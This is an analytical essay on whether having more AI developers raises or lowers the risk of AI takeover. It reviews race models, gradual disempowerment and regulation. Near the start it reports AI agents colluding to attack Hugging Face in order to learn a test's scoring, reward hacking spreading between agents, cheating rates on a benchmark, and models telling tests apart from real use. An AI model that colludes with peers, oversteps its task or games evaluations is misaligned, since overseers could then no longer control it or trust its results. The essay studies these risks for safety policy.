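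One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. The group eventually attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. About 700 agents took part, and over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

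These 1,200 agents count as close to one system in the formulas above. If each of the 533 had decided independently with a 10 percent chance of joining, about 53 would have joined, but more than 480 did. A developer running a million copies of a model therefore can't treat each copy as an independent safeguard.

The incident can't show whether agents from rival developers would cooperate as readily, because the models involved were all OpenAI's. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is a much more limited goal than taking power, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

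AIs that start out different may also become more alike through contact. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Training AIs independently therefore doesn't guarantee that they will behave independently once they can read each other's work, and a checker that catches a cheat may not stop it from spreading.

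More capable AIs could make deliberate bargains. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Two bad AIs might then agree to divide the world, which would protect them from each other but not protect people. Eric Drexler replied to this kind of worry in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), arguing that people could make collusion fragile by using AIs with different training and knowledge, giving them limited tasks and restricting what they could tell each other. Having several developers helps make training and knowledge more varied, but competition may work against limiting tasks and communication, since customers want agents that remember things and cooperate with everyone else's agents.

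#### Offense and defense

Good AIs also need to be able to defeat bad ones. If attacking is much easier than defending, one bad system may be enough for a takeover, even when all the others are good and on guard. An attacker can choose the weakest target, while defenders have to protect everything and may need their owners' permission to act.

AI may not favor attackers for long. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides keep investing more, and found that the extra investment helped the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a software defender with enough resources can find and fix most flaws before an attacker uses them. This is less reassuring for biological attacks, because human vulnerabilities can't be fixed as quickly as software flaws. AI could also favor attackers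 for a year or two before it favors defenders, which would be long enough for a takeover.

### How far developers differ

The formulas gave every developer the same p, but AIs from different developers behave very differently, at least on tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) gives further results of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

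Scores vary nearly as much among Google's models as across all the models tested, so the developer is a weak predictor of how a particular model will behave. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI had the lowest rate on this test a few months later. The smaller differences may also be noise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

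Differences like these change what a monopoly would do. Suppose five developers have a 1, 2, 5, 12 and 30 percent chance of building a bad AI, still 10 percent on average. If one bad system is enough to cause disaster, the risk with all five is 43 percent. A monopoly would reduce it to 1 percent if the safest developer survived, but only to 30 percent if the most dangerous one did. If disaster requires every system to be bad, adding a very safe developer greatly reduces the risk, provided that it fails independently of the others.

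Gray Swan's cheating rates can't be used as values of p. An agent that deletes a colleague's files to finish a task faster has shown poor judgment or a willingness to cheat, but no plan to take over. Average rates also can't be used to measure how correlated the models' cheating is, because two models that each cheat in 10 percent of runs might do so in the same scenarios or in completely different ones.

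A low rate might also mean that a model can detect tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Cheating is also easy to miss. In July, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* because its automated monitor can overlook cases.

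### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI ever seized it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a multipolar outcome in which machines do almost all work more cheaply than people. Wages might then fall below what a person needs to live on. He compared this to the fate of horses in the United States, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Owners of capital could still become very rich. Digital workers are easy to copy, so competition might drive their pay down too, to the cost of running them. Bostrom thought such a world might not last, since one actor could later come to dominate it.

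Paul Christiano described a slower loss of control in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). It is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime, because reports are easy to count. Companies and governments that handed more decisions to such AIs would see improving numbers while the world moved away from what people wanted. Eventually people would no longer understand enough to correct the problem.

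Christiano added a more violent possibility, in which some AIs might behave well only because this helps them gain influence. During a war or another crisis, a few could stop cooperating, and the disruption could lead others to do the same. No single AI would need to plan a takeover. Because the danger comes from many systems failing together, having many developers would help only if their AIs failed for different reasons.

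Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a failure that begins when companies automate their management. These companies make decisions faster than their rivals, do more and more business with each other and become too complicated for people to follow. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. Critch argues that it hardly matters which company automates first. If one refuses, another takes its place, so making each company's AI safer may not change the outcome.

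*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extended the argument from companies to governments and culture. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to obey. If AI can replace most of these people, the institutions have less reason to serve them. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines can ignore a strike or a protest. Losing influence over one institution also weakens people's influence over the others, because people with less money have less political power to protect what they have left.

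AI agents that serve their own users faithfully can still cause harm collectively. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. Agents may fail to coordinate even though they have the same goals, fight because their goals differ, or collude, which means cooperating when people need them to compete. Agents can only keep each other in check if they don't collude, but the rivalry that prevents collusion could also lead them to fight.

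### Why keeping people in charge costs ground

Most of these arguments assume that AI is cheaper or better than people at making decisions, that human supervision costs something, and that whoever pays for it is at a competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on the market.

In the earlier example, a product costs $1 per unit to make. Suppose one firm has a person check its AI's work, which adds 5 cents per unit.

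- A monopolist loses about 1 percent of its profit.
- One of two firms competing on quantity loses about 2 percent if its rival has no such check.
- One of nine firms competing on quantity loses about 10 percent.
- One of two firms competing on price loses all its customers, because the rival can charge $1.04 and still make money.

The number of firms matters, but how they compete can matter more. The pressure to remove human oversight grows when speed is important. If a person needs an hour to approve a trade that an unsupervised AI makes in a second, the opportunity may be gone. For an army, the same delay could mean losing a battle. A government that would rather keep people in command may still hand command to AI if it expects its enemies to do so.

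Supervision can pay for itself, however, when AI is unreliable. A customer whose agent cheats in half its tasks has a commercial reason to hire someone to watch it. If it cheats in only 1 percent, that reason largely disappears, so an AI that seems more trustworthy may speed up the loss of human control.

### Law, ownership, customers and common rules

Laws made by people limit what companies can do for the sake of efficiency, and courts can punish directors or dissolve a company. A legislature could require a human to approve certain decisions, just as it requires a doctor to sign a prescription. This is a strong answer as long as humans control the state. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would keep that control, since officials would also use AI to write laws and would depend on AI companies for revenue.

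People would also own the companies. An automated economy might grow very quickly, and its profits would legally belong to shareholders, who could vote to replace the management or the AI. People without shares would need another source of income, such as a state pension or a public fund. Shareholders would also need to know what to vote for. If they had AI advisers they could trust, they might vote well, and Critch's companies would be much easier to control. Without such advisers, shareholders might still have a claim to money but little influence over what the companies do.

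Customers have a simpler kind of power, because automated firms still have to sell to someone. In the example above, the supervised firm keeps its customers if they will pay 5 cents more for its product. Some would, especially in medicine or child care. But buyers often can't see how a company makes its decisions, and the benefits of human control go mostly to people other than the buyer. If wages fell, households would also account for a smaller share of spending, and more companies would make their money by selling to other companies.

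A rule that binds every firm avoids much of this, because no firm is at a disadvantage if all must pay the 5 cents. Under price competition, the price rises from $1 to $1.05 and customers cover the cost. After the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called for rules that governments and developers agree on and that are "enforced uniformly and fairly", as Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She was talking about AIs that cheat on tests, but the reasoning is the same. A national rule would still leave firms exposed to foreign rivals, and armies would need a treaty that let each side verify the other's compliance.

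### What a monopoly would change

A monopoly over frontier AI would remove the extra chances of disaster that come from having several developers. If one bad system is enough to cause a disaster, and each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of building one, going from five developers to one cuts the risk from 41 to 10 percent. A monopoly would also end conflict between rival developers' AIs, and no developer would have to drop human supervision to keep up with another. These benefits require a monopoly of capability, since a monopoly of sales would leave rivals free to build stronger AIs in-house.

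But with a single developer, people would lose whatever protection rival AIs provide. If a takeover needed all five systems to be bad, having a single developer would raise the risk from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, or from 5 percent to 10 percent if the correlation between systems were 0.5. The monopolist could still use one copy of its AI to check another, but copies of a model share its flaws, and OpenAI's agents helped each other on a large scale without anyone asking them to. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to use the monopolist's AI to investigate that same AI.

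The slower loss of control would mostly remain with a single developer, because it comes from competition among the companies and governments that use AI. Thousands of banks, law firms and manufacturers could all rent the same model and still replace their staff to keep up with each other. A monopolist could forbid this by making human supervision a condition of sale, and its customers would have no other supplier. It would then be acting as an unelected regulator, and could just as easily remove the condition or exempt itself.

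Competition between countries would also continue unless the monopoly covered the whole world. Under a worldwide monopoly, governments would no longer fear that a foreign rival would automate its army first, but they would depend on one supplier. Anyone who controlled that supplier, whether its managers, a single government or its own AI, would face no rival with comparable systems.

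## Whether more competitors make an AI race more dangerous

In the earlier example of five developers, where one bad system is enough for a takeover, the risk would rise from 41 to 67 percent if competition made each developer careless enough to double its chance of building a bad AI. The race-to-the-bottom argument explains why competition might do this. It has four premises:

1. Finishing first is worth much more than finishing second.
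2. Safety work costs speed, so a developer that does less of it is more likely to finish first.
3. A developer that slows down is still exposed to the risks its rivals take.
4. Developers can't bind one another to a common safety standard.

If all four premises are true, each developer does less safety work than it would choose for the whole group, even if there are only two developers. The premises don't imply that five would be worse than two, though people often add that claim. An extra rival changes both what a developer gains and what it risks by doing less safety work, and which changes more depends on the model. Two models that the same economist worked on give nearly opposite answers.

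### Only the winner's precautions count

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their AIs never get built.

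Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to µ (mu), the importance of capability. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If the strongest possible team takes full precautions, that point is enough for the weakest possible team to draw level when µ = 1, but it closes only a quarter of the gap when µ = 4.

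#### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues first assumed that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In that case, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount δ (delta):

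- Its chance of winning rises by δ/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to the team, so it gains δ × e × s/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by δ to cause a disaster. This costs it δ/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en). Therefore:

disaster risk = 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and zero otherwise

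At e = µ = 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. It rises because a team loses less by cutting safety as more teams join, while it gains just as much. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning will probably never finish its AI, so it has little reason to worry about that AI's safety.

The danger here depends on enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) only through their product. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1, so getting rivals to mind losing less can reduce the danger as much as merging them. When cutting corners gains little, even a race with many teams can be completely safe. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, up to eight teams would all take full precautions.

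#### When teams know more

The effect of extra teams can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team then expects to win without taking risks, so only weak teams take them. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if x is at least en − e + 1. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if even the best team is fairly weak, which becomes less likely as teams join. But a team below the threshold for complete safety takes more risk when it has more rivals.

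The overall risk depends on which effect is stronger:

- If µ is at least en − e + 1, the risk is (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1) × µ^n).
- If µ is smaller, the risk is 1 − (n × µ) / ((n + 1) × (en − e + 1)).

At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, five teams are slightly safer than two:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
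| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 7 | 0% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

The reversal is small. The risk is lowest with three or four teams, and by seven teams it is well above its level with two. Extra teams reduce the risk by a larger proportion when capability matters more. At µ = 8, the risk falls from 1.2 percent with two teams to 0.12 percent with five. But 1.2 percent is already low for this model, so extra teams help mainly in races that were fairly safe without them.

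If all teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams always increases the danger. The leader takes just enough risk to keep the second team from overtaking it, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, the second team is likely to be closer behind, which leads the leader to take more risk. At e = 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 takes full precautions, while one with a lead of 0.1 has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

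Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would be useful only in very specific situations. But a merger in their model only removes a team, whereas a real one would also combine two teams' chips and researchers, which might give the merged team a big enough lead to take more safety precautions.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

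*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes an existential catastrophe less likely. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

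Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power. Two firms with 50 units each might put 30 into speed and 20 into safety. Five firms with 20 units each, under more pressure, might put 16 into speed and 4 into safety. Total speed rises from 60 to 80 units, and the firm that reaches AGI first has done a fifth as much safety work. Even if the five firms kept the original proportions, each would put only 8 units into safety. So when firms don't share their safety work, splitting up an industry leaves the first firm to reach AGI with less of it.

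#### Racing for a prize not worth having

When the number of firms exceeds what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

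In a made-up example, safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 400 if doom occurs. Building AGI is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below 20 percent. If that chance is 17 percent with two firms, 19 percent with three and 21 percent with four, the critical market size lies between three and four.

With four firms, even the winner's expected payoff is negative, since 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 400 = −5. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still faces a 19 percent chance of doom from the other three, an expected loss of 76. If it stays in, its expected loss from doom rises to 84, but its one-in-four chance of winning is worth about 20. That reduces its overall expected loss to about 64, so it keeps racing.

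In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players are enough for this. Both suffer the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so its harm cancels out when a player compares going first with letting the other go first. In the example above, the harm does not cancel completely, because a firm that drops out makes the race slightly safer.

#### Why more resources can help or harm

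In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely when the market is below the critical size and more likely when it is above it.

A plausible reason is that whether firms benefit from getting AGI sooner depends on whether it is worth having. If it is, firms hurry partly to get it sooner. Once all firms have plenty of resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so they gain less by hurrying and can spend more on safety. If AGI has a negative expected value, firms benefit from delay, which holds them back a little. When all firms have more resources, holding back delays AGI by less, so this restraint weakens.

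A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. This policy requires someone to know whether the market is above or below the critical size, which depends on a probability of doom that nobody can measure well.

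Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that adding a cautious public project as a competitor could also help in some circumstances, partly because private firms would become more careful in response.

### The most reckless developer sets the risk

A year earlier, Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about adding competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, every player gets a working version of the technology and decides how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions, such as letting an AI do more on its own, make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

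If there is no catastrophe, a player with looseness x wins a prize with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all N players. The exponent α measures how much a small edge in looseness affects the chance of winning. When α is close to zero, all players have about the same chance, and when it is very large, the loosest player almost always wins. Winning is worth π to a player, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1.

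Polborn's example of a player with π = 0 is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When he heard that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction in the whole ocean, Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind. He was later willing to go ahead if the calculated risk was no more than about three in a million.

A player who is stricter than the loosest one can match it without adding any risk, and improves its odds by doing so. Everyone therefore ends up equally loose. How loose depends on whoever has the highest π, because that player is the most tempted to go further. The players can settle at a given level only if:

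(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ survival elasticity

The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when looseness rises by 1 percent. The left side measures the temptation to loosen a little more, and the right side measures the danger of doing so.

The effect of a third player can be found without α and one factor of π, which don't depend on N. The rest of the temptation is 1/(4 + 2π) with two players and 2/(9 + 3π) with three. The second fraction is larger when 8 + 4π > 9 + 3π, so a third player adds danger only if π is above 1. A fourth adds danger only if π is above 5, and a fifth only if it is above 11.

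Polborn worked through an example in which the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. Applying his formula with α = 3 gives:

| Players | π = 0.1 | π = 3 | π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 47.4% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 49.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 47.4% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 38.4% | 57.4% |

The race is most dangerous with two rivals when π = 0.1, with three when π = 3, and with four when π = 10.

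A player with π = 1 would be equally happy to lose the race safely or to toss a coin between victory and catastrophe. Polborn points out that almost everyone would refuse that bet, whatever the prize. But a company that counts only its own profits might accept it. If losing the race would nearly bankrupt the company, a catastrophe could hardly make its finances worse, so its π could be very large.

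Polborn's result also assumes that the newcomer is no more eager to win than the most eager existing player. If a third player with π = 0.5 joins two with π = 0.1, the risk rises from 6.7 to 22 percent. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is unusually reckless, and in this model the most reckless developer determines how fast everyone moves.

The percentages describe the best outcome the players could settle on. There is always a worse one, in which everyone drops all restrictions, because a player who keeps some when no one else does only lowers its own chance of winning. Polborn expects players to coordinate on the best outcome, but coordinating is probably easier for two players than for ten.

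### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in whose safety matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information race, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, so the expected harm from a small cut in safety is less than half as large with five teams as with two. In Polborn's model, the loosest player endangers everyone whether it wins or not, so being reckless is about as dangerous for it with ten players as with two. The benefit of being reckless, however, shrinks as players are added. At α = 3, loosening by 1 percent adds 0.75 percentage points to a player's chance of winning against one rival, but only 0.48 against four.

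The winner-only assumption suits a race that gives the first developer a decisive strategic advantage, because later AIs then never matter. Polborn's assumption suits a world in which several developers have similar AI and any of them could cause a catastrophe. But he assumes the dangerous level is the same for everyone, so ten equally loose developers are no more dangerous than one. If ten developers each had an independent 2.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 23 percent, more than three times the risk with two developers in his example. His result therefore depends on failures being highly correlated.

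Some of the disagreement is about how bad it is to lose. The formula π = e/(1 − e) converts Armstrong and colleagues' enmity, e, into Polborn's prize valuation, π. An enmity of 0.5 gives π = 1, the point at which a third player starts to add danger in Polborn's model. At an enmity of 1, π is infinite and every extra player adds danger in that model too. So if developers think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, more competitors make the race more dangerous in both models. The models still conflict when enmity is below 0.5.

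The effect of another competitor also depends on whether it adds resources to the industry or takes them from existing firms. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Polborn includes budgets, so a newcomer doesn't take anything from the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold total resources constant in their result about splitting up an industry. This is reasonable for the next year or so, because the supply of advanced chips is limited and a new developer has to outbid the existing ones. Over a decade, a newcomer's money also pays for more chips and data centers. The effect of another competitor depends, too, on whether each lab adds to the total hazard. In Gan's model, labs race harder as their number grows if the total hazard doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each lab adds its own hazard, they may slow down while the total risk still rises.

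If a small lead is very decisive, the number of rivals has little effect on the risk. At µ = 0.1 and e = 1, the risk in the no-information race is 95 percent with two teams and 98 percent with five, so a merger would barely reduce it. In Polborn's example with π = 0.1, raising α from 3 to 30 increases the risk with two players from 6.7 to 42 percent, much more than any change in the number of players does. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

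#### When an accident hurts only the firm that causes it

More competitors can make a race more dangerous even if a disaster harms only the team that causes it. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams copy the most successful strategies. Unsafe teams work faster but may lose everything they have won. If the prize is close and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, everyone does better when all teams are safe, as long as the chance of disaster is above 33 percent. But safe behavior spreads only if that chance is above 78 percent with two teams, or 94 percent with five, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race. When the prize is far away, teams that stay safe only while the others do can keep the race safe.

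Competition may make everyday accidents less likely. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers firms that build products on another company's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such mistakes can bring fines or damage the agency's reputation, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it take business from rivals. Competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, although the company supplying the model may spend too little. This reasoning does not apply to a catastrophe that destroys careful and careless firms alike.

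#### How many firms would race at all

All these calculations assume a fixed number of competitors, but firms decide whether to enter. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a winner-takes-all contest in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses. Only the most competitive teams take part, because the others would be paying for research with almost no chance of winning. The features that make a race dangerous can therefore also limit the number of competitors. A policy that makes the prize less winner-takes-all might reduce the pressure on existing rivals while attracting new ones.

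In these models, adding a second developer matters more than adding any later one. A single team in Armstrong and colleagues' race has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions, and a sole player in Polborn's model gains nothing by loosening its precautions. Both results come from assuming that developers cut corners only to get ahead of a rival. A real monopolist might hurry to earn its profits sooner. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this by modeling a monopolist that keeps advancing until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk. In that case, a merger from two developers to one would reduce the danger without eliminating it. A merger from three to two could even increase the danger slightly, if Polborn is right and the developers fear catastrophe much more than losing.

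## What would make racing firms slow down

A lab that could finish a month sooner has to weigh the benefit of finishing early against the danger of going faster. The number of rivals affects that choice, but so do the size of the prize, who bears the risk, how far ahead the leader is and whether rivals can see what the leader is doing. The other factors could all change even if no firm entered or left the market.

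### What a month of delay costs a lab

Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Each of N labs picks a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, puts 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Faster research ends the period sooner, but the lab then reaches each dangerous level of capability with less safety knowledge. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything they stood to gain.

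Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If one more month of delay by every lab would lower H by 0.01, the month is worth 1 percent. A month is worth more when labs are going fast. Each lab slows down until the value of a month has fallen to its hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the discount rate, the share of its value a payoff loses if it arrives a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and Gan sets it at 0.075. π is the prize's share of the total the labs have at stake, which Gan sets at 50 percent. The rest is what the labs keep whether they win or not.

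With three labs, the hurdle works out as follows:

1. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent, an improvement of one-twentieth. Half of the lab's expected payoff comes from the prize, so the payoff rises by 2.5 percent.
2. Getting the payoff a month earlier adds 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.
3. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove by slowing together. A month therefore has to be worth 3 × 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the lab will accept the delay.

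Slowing down would also protect the stakes of the lab's rivals, but the lab earns nothing for that. The catastrophe risk that a developer's speed imposes on others is called the hazard externality. If a rule sets the same research share for every lab, the labs take the whole hazard into account, and no lab falls behind another. The hurdle is then only r, or 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

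| Situation | Hurdle, per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
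| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent risk of AI takeover is an assumption of Gan's model. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026, which supposed "for the sake of example" that a full-speed race would last a year and a half and carry that risk. Gan also assumed that labs at full speed put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to match. The model therefore can't show that a race would be this fast or this dangerous, but it can show how much the danger would change with the number of labs or the size of the prize if those assumptions were right.

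The common rule in the table would nearly halt capability research, with labs spending less than a thousandth of their computing power on it for almost six years. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, it could at best reduce the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

Slowing down also helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. Without that progress, delay would just prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow the labs.

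The rows for two and four labs assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same regardless of the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, the formula gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Labs then race hardest when there are three, though the total risk keeps rising up to five.

### How much of the race is about the prize

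Removing the prize for speed lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the prize then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65 percent of the gap.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard triples the weight of every benefit of speed relative to the hazard, and the largest of those benefits is the prize.

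The prize matters less if the danger is lower. When Gan repeated the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, removing the prize closed 69 percent of the gap when done first and 20 percent when done second, an average of 44 percent. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality alone make labs put more than half of their computing power into research. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though those figures don't assume a full-speed race. Labs that shared the typical researcher's view might therefore race even without a prize.

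### One careful lab

If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power and the others are free to respond, they cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, because each is now more likely to win anyway and has more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab.

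Milder restraint also works less well when only one lab adopts it. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, whereas a rule that made all three labs do so would lower it to 52 percent. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one lab would even lead the others to speed up.

A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold in this model either. When every lab is going slowly, the danger is low, so speeding up a little adds hardly any risk. At the pace set by the common rule, a month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, and each lab would need it to be worth 8.3 percent to choose the delay.

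Requiring more safety work helps, but labs use part of the benefit to go faster. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the racing labs would put all the rest into capability research. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their speed. The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as it is.

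*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found the same tendency in a model of two countries. When a risky technology becomes safer, the countries may deploy more powerful versions of it, which can cancel the improvement or even make the overall risk higher than before.

### Publishing every finding

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, both the hazard externality and the reward for speed would disappear. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so extra research by one would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise the shared danger in the same proportion. Each lab's tradeoff between speed and danger would then match that of a common rule, and in Gan's model the labs slow to that rule's pace.

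The result depends on labs publishing all their research immediately. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to hurry again. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the published findings. It doesn't explain why a lab with a lead would agree to give it up.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building AI whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and others have objected that this comparison is wrong if the danger is serious.

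Suppose a developer values winning at 1, losing at −1, a catastrophe at −9, and nobody building AI at 0. The first AI built determines the outcome, and it causes a catastrophe with probability p.

- If the rival builds, building is always better. The catastrophe is equally likely either way, and joining the race gives an even chance of winning.
- If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p) − 9p, which is positive only when p is below 10 percent.

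Below 10 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, each developer prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to give up. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 percent.

In a stag hunt, each side will keep an agreement without the threat of penalties if it is confident that the other side will too. Two lab leaders described roughly these preferences at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable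 agreement would be very hard to reach.

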